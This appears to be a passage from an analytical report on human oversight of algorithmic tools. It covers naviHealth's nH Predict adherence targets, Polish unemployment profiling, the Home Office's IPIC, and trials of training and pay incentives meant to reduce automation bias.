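Unlike elected judges, who answer to voters, most overseers answer to an employer, which can put more direct pressure on them not to override. A company that manages care for American health insurers reportedly gave staff a target for staying close to its tool's predictions. Polish job centres made counsellors justify in writing any change to a computer's decision. The British Home Office reportedly asks officials for an explanation when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. Rules like these probably discourage overrides, but it is much harder to say by how much, because none of the evidence compares these staff with similar staff working under different rules.

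### nH Predict and the length-of-stay target

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. More than half of those eligible now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which the government pays a private insurer a set amount per member to provide the same basic benefits. Insurers therefore make more money when members use less care. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, states that a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average in 2022, while thirty days of care at home cost about $1,907.

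nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need such care after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, works for several insurers and has belonged to UnitedHealth Group, the parent company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, since 2020. A lawsuit against the group, as The Hospitalist summarises it, describes the tool as comparing a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of 6 million patients to produce a target discharge date.

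Critics allege that the tool is biased towards shorter care. This need not be a bias against any demographic group, since a tool that sent everyone home three days early would treat all groups alike. One possible cause is training data from past stays that ended too early. The physician and bias researcher Ziad Obermeyer told the health news outlet STAT, in remarks reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. If poorer patients left earliest, the tool could also disadvantage people who resemble them.

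Ars Technica reports that naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the tool predicted, and narrowed this to 1% in 2023. The target comes from internal documents that STAT obtained. Ross and Herman of STAT describe a patient for whom the tool predicted 16.6 days, which would make 3% about 12 hours and 1% about four. If managers applied the target to each patient, one extra day would have broken it. If they applied it to an average, a case manager with 20 such patients could have added about three days in total under the 1% target, and any further extension would have required shortening another patient's stay.

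Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal, according to Ars Technica. One told STAT that the company fired her both for missing it and for falling behind on her paperwork. Overriding the tool could also require approval from superiors. STAT (2023) reported that employees complained in 2021 that superiors were rejecting their attempts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Some of the patients still needed daily infusions to treat infections.

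These employees evidently thought the tool was wrong but could not act on that judgement, so training them to recognise its mistakes would have changed little. But people who complain or lose their jobs may not be typical, and their accounts don't show how often other case managers wanted to override a prediction.

The company disputes this account. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News (*Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*) that nH Predict helps with discharge planning and is not used in coverage decisions, and that its predictions "are estimates only". UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. UnitedHealthcare and two other large insurers also told the Senate subcommittee that only physicians may issue a final denial on medical grounds.

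These statements could be true even if the target existed. A physician might sign every refusal while case managers worked to end each stay on the predicted day. The physician might also consult the prediction. In the case of the patient with the 16.6-day prediction, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, and naviHealth issued a payment denial two days later. The patient belonged to a different insurer's plan, and a single case cannot show how common this practice was.

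### What the Senate inquiry found

The subcommittee obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It found that UnitedHealthcare initially refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, while its refusal rate for care of all kinds rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. The refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold, and the subcommittee reported that these refusals accelerated once naviHealth began managing post-acute care.

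CVS's refusal rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable over the same period, which makes it less likely that something affecting all insurers, such as the pandemic, caused the rise at UnitedHealthcare. But UnitedHealthcare was changing several things at once. In 2021 it tested another model that made reviews faster and refusals more common. According to the company's minutes, refusals increased because of evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. The overall rise in refusals therefore can't be attributed to nH Predict.

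The figures also do not test the reported target, because they count requests for approval before care, whereas the target concerned when care should end. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cites media reports for the claim that naviHealth used AI to set lengths of stay. The subcommittee itself obtained a 2022 presentation in which a naviHealth coordinator uses nH Predict "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement" for a patient in hospital. This suggests that the tool influenced where patients went, though recommending one placement is not the same as refusing to pay for another.

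The report calls the refusal data troubling whether the refusals came from software or human judgement. It also warns that nurses and doctors may face pressure to rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendations, and it asks regulators to guard against this. It doesn't measure how often reviewers departed from a recommendation. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office later announced in a press release that he and a Republican colleague, Josh Hawley, had demanded more records from the three insurers.

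### The lawsuit and the problem of measuring adherence

Families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the companies used nH Predict to refuse care systematically. UnitedHealth says the case has no merit. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reported on 29 September 2026 that the suit had survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information. Neither development proves the allegations.

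The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from this lawsuit and refers to the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. According to the complaint, only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is weak evidence about refusals that weren't appealed.

Close agreement between predicted and actual stays would not show that the tool was accurate either. If case managers end stays on the predicted day, the predictions will come true whether or not patients were ready to leave. If naviHealth then added those stays to its database, the tool's later predictions would be based partly on stays it had influenced.

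In a better test, independent clinicians would review a random sample of cases without seeing the prediction. The US health department's Inspector General did something similar for Medicare Advantage refusals from 2019, and found that 13% of the refused requests in its sample met Medicare's coverage rules. Applying the same method to naviHealth's cases from before and after the company narrowed the target would show whether more patients lost care they were entitled to. But other changes made at the same time could explain any increase, unless some case managers had kept the old target.

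### Polish counsellors and the typed justification

Polish job centres used a profiling tool to sort unemployed people from 2014 to 2019. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes the tool as a simple set of scoring rules. It scored the answers to 24 questions and assigned each person to one of three profiles. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview. About a third of people received the third profile, which excluded them from most training and employment programmes.

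AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the country's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and capable of discrimination. The system scored women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile.

Counsellors could change a profile, but they rarely did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites ministry figures showing that counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. Both figures can be true because counsellors had 234 clients on average, and 0.58% of 234 is between one and two people.

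A counsellor who wanted to change a profile had to type a justification. The software displayed a warning that it recorded all such changes and that the ministry could check them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite the time this took and the prospect of ministry checks as one reason counsellors were reluctant to make changes. AlgorithmWatch says that staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. A similar fear of blame may have influenced Kentucky's judges, though the counsellors' critics would have been their own superiors.

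The time pressure was severe. Interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and most took four minutes or less in 2015. Spending two minutes on a written justification would have made a five-minute interview 40% longer.

Counsellors also had a reason to leave people in the third profile. They might see someone in the second profile as often as once a week but someone in the third as rarely as twice a year, so moving a client up would have meant more work. One counsellor called it "a big plus" that third-profile clients needed so little attention, because it left time for people she could help. Job centres with better results also received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses, so they had a financial reason to concentrate on people likely to find jobs.

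The ministry's guidance did little to help counsellors notice unfair scores. Its handbook said they could change a profile if a client's attitude did not seem to match their answers, and training materials presented unemployed people as likely to cheat. A counsellor who followed this advice might override the tool to catch a dishonest client, but would have no particular reason to question a single mother's low score.

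### Changes that never counted as overrides

The 0.58% figure understates counsellors' influence, because they could affect a profile before the computer calculated it. The ministry advised them not to show clients the list of possible answers. Counsellors asked open questions and then decided which boxes to tick. Homelessness, for example, was not among the 22 listed obstacles to finding work. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the lack of an address put employers off, and "lack of job search skills" if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score.

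Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and sometimes worked around it without openly correcting it. An auditor who looked only at recorded changes would miss these workarounds. They were not necessarily fairer than the tool, since a counsellor who decides in advance that homeless people belong in the third profile replaces the tool's bias with their own.

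In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, so the low override rate should not be read as approval either. Job centres may still have thought that most individual profiles were right and disliked the system for other reasons.

Counsellors may therefore have left profiles alone because they agreed with them, because changing them was too much trouble, or because they had already steered the answers. The override rate cannot separate these explanations, since every job centre had the same software and justification rule. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, concludes that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped oversight of the tool. The ministry could have learnt more by dropping the written justification in some randomly chosen job centres, then comparing the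 recorded changes and the answers counsellors entered there with those in other centres.

Poland abolished profiling in June 2019. *Profiling help for an unemployed person* (Flaszyńska, 2020) reports that it had become a routine procedure by then. The legal reason for abolishing it was a 2018 Constitutional Tribunal ruling, not counsellors' failure to correct the tool. The Tribunal ruled that parliament, rather than the government, should have decided which personal data the tool could use.

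### Unequal paperwork at the Home Office

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained the department's training materials, says the recommendations cover deportations, bail conditions and cases under the settlement scheme for EU citizens. The group says the materials show that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one.

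Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), filed in August, asks the UK's data protection and freedom of information regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), to act against IPIC and a second tool used for electronic monitoring. It includes partly redacted Home Office manuals for caseworkers and managers, along with a training guide. The campaigners interpret the design as pushing officials towards accepting recommendations, but they report no figures on how officials behaved.

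The Home Office had defended IPIC in an earlier case about access to its rules. In a statement quoted by the ICO, it said that the tool only makes recommendations, which staff can accept or reject, and that "There are no targets on levels of accept and rejects." It also said that IPIC is not trained on data, does no profiling and is not an automated decision-making tool.

If that is right, IPIC's officials don't face the kind of target reported at naviHealth. But even if no manager counts rejections, an official with a long queue of cases can still have a reason to accept the AI's recommendations, because agreeing is faster. The effect is likely to be greatest when the official has a concern but would struggle to put it into words.

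Asking staff to explain why they rejected a recommendation can discourage careless rejections and show the tool's designers where its rules go wrong. Making overrides harder can also improve decisions, as Allegheny County's approval rule may have done, if the recommendations are better than what staff would do alone. It is difficult for outsiders to judge whether that is true of IPIC. In *Home Office* (2024), the ICO ruled that the department could withhold parts of IPIC's rules to protect immigration controls. The ruling did not address whether the tool was fair or its oversight effective.

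A low rejection rate would be hard to interpret here too, but it would be more worrying because the rules are so broad. The Home Office told the regulator that each rule applies to "the widest possible pool of records", which managers can then narrow down. Such rules should produce many unsuitable recommendations. If officials rejected almost none, either managers had narrowed the pool very well or officials were approving cases they should have questioned.

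*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that agencies should have to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt a tool. The Home Office could gather such evidence by dropping the explanation requirement for a random half of its teams. Experienced officials would then review a sample of cases from both halves, without knowing what the tool had recommended. If the teams without the requirement rejected more recommendations and the reviewers mostly agreed with their decisions, the requirement had been suppressing good overrides; if the reviewers mostly disagreed, it had been preventing bad ones.

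## Whether training improves oversight

Dropping the paperwork for rejections would help only if officials could tell which recommendations deserved rejection. Training, which some laws call for, is meant to give overseers that ability. Most trials tested whether people catch factual errors in AI advice, and several had no untrained group for comparison. The evidence suggests a short lesson can make people follow AI less often without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Practice in checking answers looks more promising, but researchers have barely tested either kind of training on recommendations biased against a group.

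### Four kinds of training

General AI literacy courses explain how AI systems work, where they go wrong and how to use them, so that people have realistic expectations. Warnings that overseers may be prone to automation bias are meant to make them check more. In other training, people practise on cases in which the system is wrong, so they learn what its mistakes look like and get used to looking for them. Anti-prejudice training is meant to weaken people's own preferences for or against a group.

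Anti-prejudice training might help when the unfairness comes from the overseer. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, for example, German overseers continued to favour Germans even when the AI was fair. But overseers do not learn about the AI from such training. Participants in the Washington CV experiment had no significant racial preference of their own for training to reduce, yet their choices reflected the AI's preferences. Taking an implicit association test first did not significantly change this.

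A trial of training has to report responses to correct and incorrect advice separately, because more overrides would not prove that oversight had improved. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With one interface, people followed 68% of the correct advice and overrode 44% of the incorrect advice. With another, they followed 77% and overrode 35%. The second group relied on the AI more but was no better at distinguishing correct advice from incorrect. Training that only made people suspicious would have the reverse effect, increasing overrides of both kinds of advice without helping people tell them apart.

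### Trained physicians and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

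According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians had to name three possible diagnoses for each case, give evidence for and against each, choose the most likely one and propose next steps. Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which advice each physician had received.

| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
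|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The differences in the last column come from a statistical model, so they do not exactly match the gaps between the averages.

The errors affected only three of the six cases, so their effect on those cases was probably about twice as large as the table suggests. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the accuracy of the top diagnosis was about 62% where the advice was wrong and about 90% where it was right. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the errors may have been larger still.

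However, overreliance may not explain all of this loss. The comparison group received correct advice on the same three cases, so its scores may have been raised by that help. A physician who was given wrong advice and recognised the error, but could not find the right diagnosis alone, would also have scored lower. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a group without ChatGPT or a record of each physician's answer before seeing the advice.

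The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice. Because every participant had taken the course, it cannot show whether training reduced that vulnerability. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. Measuring the effect of training would require four groups, with both trained and untrained physicians split between sound and flawed advice.

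Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then asked them to rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Sixty-five students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. They evidently noticed that it had changed their minds, but apparently could not tell whether the change was for the better. Here too, everyone attended the lecture, so its effect is unknown.

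Skill at the task itself seems to offer some protection against wrong AI recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers could not randomly assign experience, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. But experienced readers are more likely to have a firm opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's, which a 20-hour course about AI cannot provide.

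### Warnings and practice in simulators

Older research on automation did compare different kinds of training. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment in which 144 students operated a flight simulator, alone or in pairs. They had to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events that needed a response, but it gave six wrong instructions and missed six events. All the students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

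Students told only that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group also learnt about automation bias, the errors it causes and how to prevent them. They followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen nor having a second person in the crew made a detectable difference.

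This is fairly good evidence that explaining automation bias can work better than ordering people to check. But students who had heard the explanation followed 43% of the wrong instructions, even though their instruments showed the correct information. The explanation also had no effect on omission errors, in which students missed something the aid had failed to flag. Unfair systems often do harm by omission, as when a hiring tool never shows a recruiter a qualified applicant.

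In a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 participants used an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control plant. Those who had encountered some of the aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had not. This is encouraging because insufficient checking was associated with following wrong advice. Checking was useful in the simulator because the plant's readings could reveal a wrong diagnosis, but an applicant's file may contain nothing that reveals bias.

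### Recent studies with an untrained group

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian high-school students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a version that also explained how it works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, which took about four minutes to read. The students then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

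| | Brief introduction | AI-literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct answers | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |

The fall in acceptance of correct answers was statistically significant, but the fall for wrong answers was small enough to be chance. Students who had read the longer text accepted correct answers about 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 25 points for the other students. The text may therefore have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT in general without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

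With so few students, these estimates are very uncertain, and a four-minute text is a weak test of training. Puppart and Aru also cite experiments with better results. Chiang and Yin (2021) reduced overreliance with a short text warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. Morrill and Noetel (2023) used a five-minute text that reduced both overreliance and the tendency to ignore good advice. Readers of Chiang and Yin's text learned of a situation in which the AI was likely to fail, which may be more useful than learning only that it sometimes fails.

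Two other experiments suggest that knowing an AI is fallible does little to improve oversight. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports that Peters and Scharlau asked people to classify images with advice from an AI that became less reliable during the experiment. Encouraging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues told participants that a language model was right most of the time, but not always. After researching its answers online, participants became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Telling overseers to investigate may therefore help little if they mainly find support for the AI's answers.

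A longer, more practical course had better results in a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. In the workshop, pupils predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the response and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve science problems, each with a suggested prompt. The pupils did not know that half of these prompts left out important information.

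Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% among the other pupils. The two groups accepted good prompts at similar rates (74% and 79%). After accepting a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked follow-up questions 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's responses more accurately and got modestly higher scores for their own answers. They seem to have applied their extra scrutiny mainly to poor prompts, although the researchers could not establish statistically that the workshop affected acceptance of poor prompts more than acceptance of good ones.

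This study is weaker than a randomised trial because timetables determined which classes attended the workshop. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test, so those who took it may have been more diligent. A test two days later cannot show whether the habit would last through months of repetitive casework.

These studies measured what people did, and self-rated AI literacy is a poor substitute for that. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), adults who did a role-playing exercise about how language models learn rated their AI literacy higher than a comparison group did, but trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' questionnaire answers did not reliably predict their behaviour or scores. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people with more AI literacy overestimated their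 performance with ChatGPT more than others did. That finding is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to judge a course by how competent staff feel afterwards.

It is still unclear whether people can apply what they learn to a new task. *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, a trial registered with the AEA RCT Registry in August 2026, will examine this by gradually withdrawing guidance as participants learn.

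### Showing physicians which advice to check

The follow-up trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested help given during diagnosis rather than more training. It gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, followed by an accuracy rating for the particular recommendation, averaged across three language models from different families.

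Each rating came with a coloured light. According to a trial listing on Syfrah (2026), red meant that the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant that it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green meant complete agreement. The physicians could therefore concentrate on the recommendations that looked doubtful.

Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This figure combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it does not show how the signals affected each. The average would be about the same if scores rose 15 points with wrong advice and did not change with right advice, or if they rose 20 points with wrong advice and fell 5 points with right advice. A hospital would need the separate figures to know whether the signals only helped physicians reject wrong advice or also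 made them less likely to follow right advice.

The two trials differ too much to show that the signals removed about half of the 14-point loss in the earlier one. The new trial used a different version of ChatGPT and different scoring, with up to 18 points for the top diagnosis in each case instead of two. It also tested the accuracy reminder and the case-by-case signals together, so either could have been responsible. Every physician had at least ten hours of training, so the result suggests that such signals can add something to training, but not that they can replace it.

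Signals based on agreement between models could fail badly at detecting unfairness, because the models may share a bias, such as the preference for White names that Wilson and colleagues found in three language models. If an employer used models like these to check one another's shortlists, the models might all agree on a biased recommendation. The recruiter would then see that they agreed and have even less reason to question the recommendation.

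### From wrong answers to unfair recommendations

Systematic bias, like isolated errors, can mislead professionals. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate at diagnosing hospital patients. Each patient had a correct diagnosis, and clinicians could look for evidence of it in the case description, but a recruiter choosing between four similar CVs has no correct answer to find.

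Even when each case has a correct answer, an overseer may need to see many cases to recognise a bias. In the earlier welfare example, the tool wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants in group A and 20% in group B. An analyst who knew the truth about every claim would need about 200 honest claimants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a conventional statistical test. An overseer who reviews only flagged claims never sees most of those claimants, and training cannot help the overseer spot a pattern in unseen cases.

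Overseers also get little feedback at work. In a simulator, the trainer knows every correct answer and can point out a mistake at once, whereas employers and lenders rarely learn how the people they rejected would have turned out. Overseers in hiring and lending could therefore work with a biased tool for years without learning to recognise its mistakes.

If training only makes overseers more suspicious of a biased tool, it may reduce the number of people the tool harms without making its treatment of different groups more equal. Suppose the welfare overseer learns to distrust the tool and clears a quarter of its flags at random. The share of honest people flagged falls from 10% to 7.5% in group A and from 20% to 15% in group B. Honest people in group B are still twice as likely as those in group A to be investigated, and the agency now misses 55% of the fraud instead of 40%.

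Practice on failures could still help if trainers built cases that made the bias visible. They could run the same file through the tool twice, changing only the applicant's name or gender, and show trainees both recommendations. Trainees would see how large the bias was and which group it favoured. The comparison would miss a bias that worked through other details, such as an applicant's university, unless trainers changed those too. Trainees would also need practice on sound recommendations, or they might start favouring the disadvantaged group in every case.

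To test such a course, an organisation could randomly assign some overseers to take it and give the others ordinary AI-literacy training. Several months later, both groups would review the same mixture of biased and sound recommendations under their normal workload. If the course worked, the overseers who took it would override more of the biased recommendations than the others did and accept just as many of the sound ones, for applicants from every demographic group.

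## Pay, workload and time pressure

Checking an AI recommendation takes effort, so even a rational overseer who has learnt to recognise the tool's mistakes will sometimes accept a recommendation they could have improved. Experiments show that pay, extra work and deadlines can change how often people accept AI advice. They provide much less evidence that better incentives make decisions more accurate, and none of them involved bias against a group.

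### When accepting is worth more than checking

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) models an overseer who can either accept the AI's answer or work the case out alone. The overseer gains γ if the final decision is right and loses β if it is wrong. An overseer who works the case out also loses λ in time and attention, whatever the result. P_AI is the probability that the AI is right, and P_H is the probability that the overseer would be right alone.

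On average, accepting is worth γ × P_AI − β × (1 − P_AI). Working alone is worth γ × P_H − β × (1 − P_H) − λ. A rational overseer accepts when accepting is worth at least as much as working alone, which simplifies to:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

If effort were no burden, the overseer would accept the AI's recommendation only when the AI was at least as likely to be right as they were. The burden of effort, λ, lowers this threshold by λ/(γ + β), where γ + β is what the overseer has at stake.

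Suppose an overseer gains 10 points for a right decision and loses 10 for a wrong one. Working a case out alone takes 2 points' worth of effort and gives the right answer 85% of the time, so it earns 5 points on average. Accepting the AI's recommendation earns more than that if the AI is right more than 75% of the time (0.85 − 2/20). If the AI is right 80% of the time, accepting earns 6 points on average, so the overseer accepts and makes five more mistakes per hundred cases than they would have made alone.

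If a manager then shortens the deadlines, so that time spent on one case weighs twice as heavily, λ rises to 4 and the threshold falls to 0.65. The overseer will now accept advice from a tool that is wrong in a third of cases, although they are just as skilled as before.

Harm to the applicant enters the formula only if the overseer bears some of it. Suppose a wrong decision does the applicant harm equivalent to 200 points. If the overseer bears none of this, the threshold stays at 0.75. If a guilty conscience or the risk of a complaint makes the overseer bear a tenth of it, β rises from 10 to 30 and the threshold to 0.80. An overseer who bore all of it would have a threshold of 0.84 and would check almost every case in which they could do better than the AI.

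Under the same rule, an overseer could knowingly accept biased recommendations. Suppose the tool is right about 90% of applicants from one group and 78% from another, and the overseer would be right about 85% of both. With a threshold of 75%, the overseer accepts every recommendation, so 22% of decisions about the second group are wrong instead of 15%. Telling the overseer that the tool is worse for this group changes nothing, because 78% is still above the threshold. Disclosure would change the overseer's decisions only if checking took less time or effort, the overseer had more at stake or the tool were less accurate.

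Holstein and colleagues suggest addressing this kind of overreliance by changing incentives, not by training people, but under their formula both could help. Training that raised the overseer's accuracy from 85% to 90% would raise the threshold from 0.75 to 0.80. Halving the effort cost would do the same, which an organisation might achieve through a lighter caseload or practice that made checking quicker.

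The rule also assumes that overseers know how often they and the AI are right. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a theoretical paper by De Véricourt and Gurkan showing that people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, partly because they don't experiment enough. The Joint Research Centre's overseers mostly ignored recommendations that would have earned them more. That fits the rule only if they underrated the AI's accuracy or overrated their own.

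### Paying people to work cases out

An employer could try to cancel the effort cost by paying overseers a bonus, θ, for every case they work out alone and get right. The threshold then becomes P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β). In the example with an effort cost of 2, a bonus of about 2.35 points brings the threshold back to 0.85. A bonus of 5 points raises it to 0.96, so the overseer would reject advice from an AI that is right 95% of the time. Employers rarely know any of these quantities precisely, so they could easily pay too much or too little.

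Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people recruited online in the United States. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and confidence level, then chose whether to accept the answer or classify the image themselves. Putting more effort into one image left less time for the rest.

The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to each of three pay schemes. Standard pay was 6 pence for every correct answer. The flat-bonus scheme paid 3 pence for a correct answer and another 3 pence if the participant had classified the image themselves. The targeted-bonus scheme also paid 3 pence for a correct answer, but added 6 pence for classifying an image correctly when the AI's confidence was low and nothing when it was high. The maximum was £1.80 in every scheme.

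| | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accepted the AI's answer without classifying the image | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to classify the image but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |

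Both bonuses clearly changed how people worked, but the differences in overall accuracy may be due to chance. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as highly significant, yet the targeted bonus raised accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations. With two groups of 60 people, a difference that small would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, which is far from significant, but the paper reports 5.04. The researchers gave more weight to participants with more precise results, and their test seems to have counted these weights as extra participants. In an ordinary test, the falls in acceptance would easily be significant, but even the gain of about seven percentage points on images that people usually judge better than the AI does probably would not be.

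People on standard pay chose fairly well when to rely on the AI. They accepted its answer for 73% of the images on which it was usually better and for 22% of those on which people were usually better. These figures fell to 30% and 15% with the flat bonus, and to 52% and 13% with the targeted bonus. Both bonuses therefore reduced acceptance more on the images where the AI was usually better.

The flat bonus also encouraged gaming. Many participants chose to classify an image themselves, then submitted the AI's answer, which they had just seen, to collect the extra 3 pence. Some of these matches must have been honest, since two correct answers will always agree. But participants admitted to the tactic, and one wrote that when they and the AI agreed they would "go ahead and take the additional bonus payment". A manager who counted only how often staff accepted a recommendation outright would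 therefore have greatly overestimated how well the flat bonus worked.

Participants on the targeted bonus found the work more mentally demanding and completed fewer images. Multiplying the averages in the table gives about 15 correct answers per person in five minutes, compared with 16 on standard pay and 17 with the flat bonus. An agency with a backlog might reasonably prefer standard pay, unless its mistakes had serious consequences.

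### Extra work for each correction

A much larger experiment found that a bonus made no consistent difference. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant judged whether the AI's figure was correct for ten tables. The researchers scored the last seven judgements, and the AI's figure was wrong in four of those.

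Half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them. Separately, the researchers offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%. They also varied whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong, but this had no meaningful effect on later answers.

The extra work of entering the right figure discouraged people from rejecting the AI's figures. Those who had to do it let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model.

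This experiment is the closest available test of the paperwork that Polish counsellors and Home Office officials faced, because the researchers randomly assigned the extra work. It supports the suspicion that such rules suppress overrides, but not the claim that they make decisions worse. The effect was weak, though the extra work was only entering a number from a table, which is far less trouble than writing a justification that a ministry might inspect.

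The two experiments paid people for different things, which would explain why their results on pay seem to conflict. Holstein and colleagues paid people for working alone, so people chose to work alone. Beck and colleagues paid for accuracy, but accuracy did not improve. It also barely changed in the image experiment. These results suggest that paying people can more easily make their judgement look independent than make it better.

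The bonuses also differed greatly in value. A participant with an average chance of finishing in the top 10% could expect 7.5 pence for ten tables, or less than a penny a minute. Participants in the image experiment spent about 12 seconds on each image and could earn an extra 3 pence for it, or about 15 pence a minute. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach.

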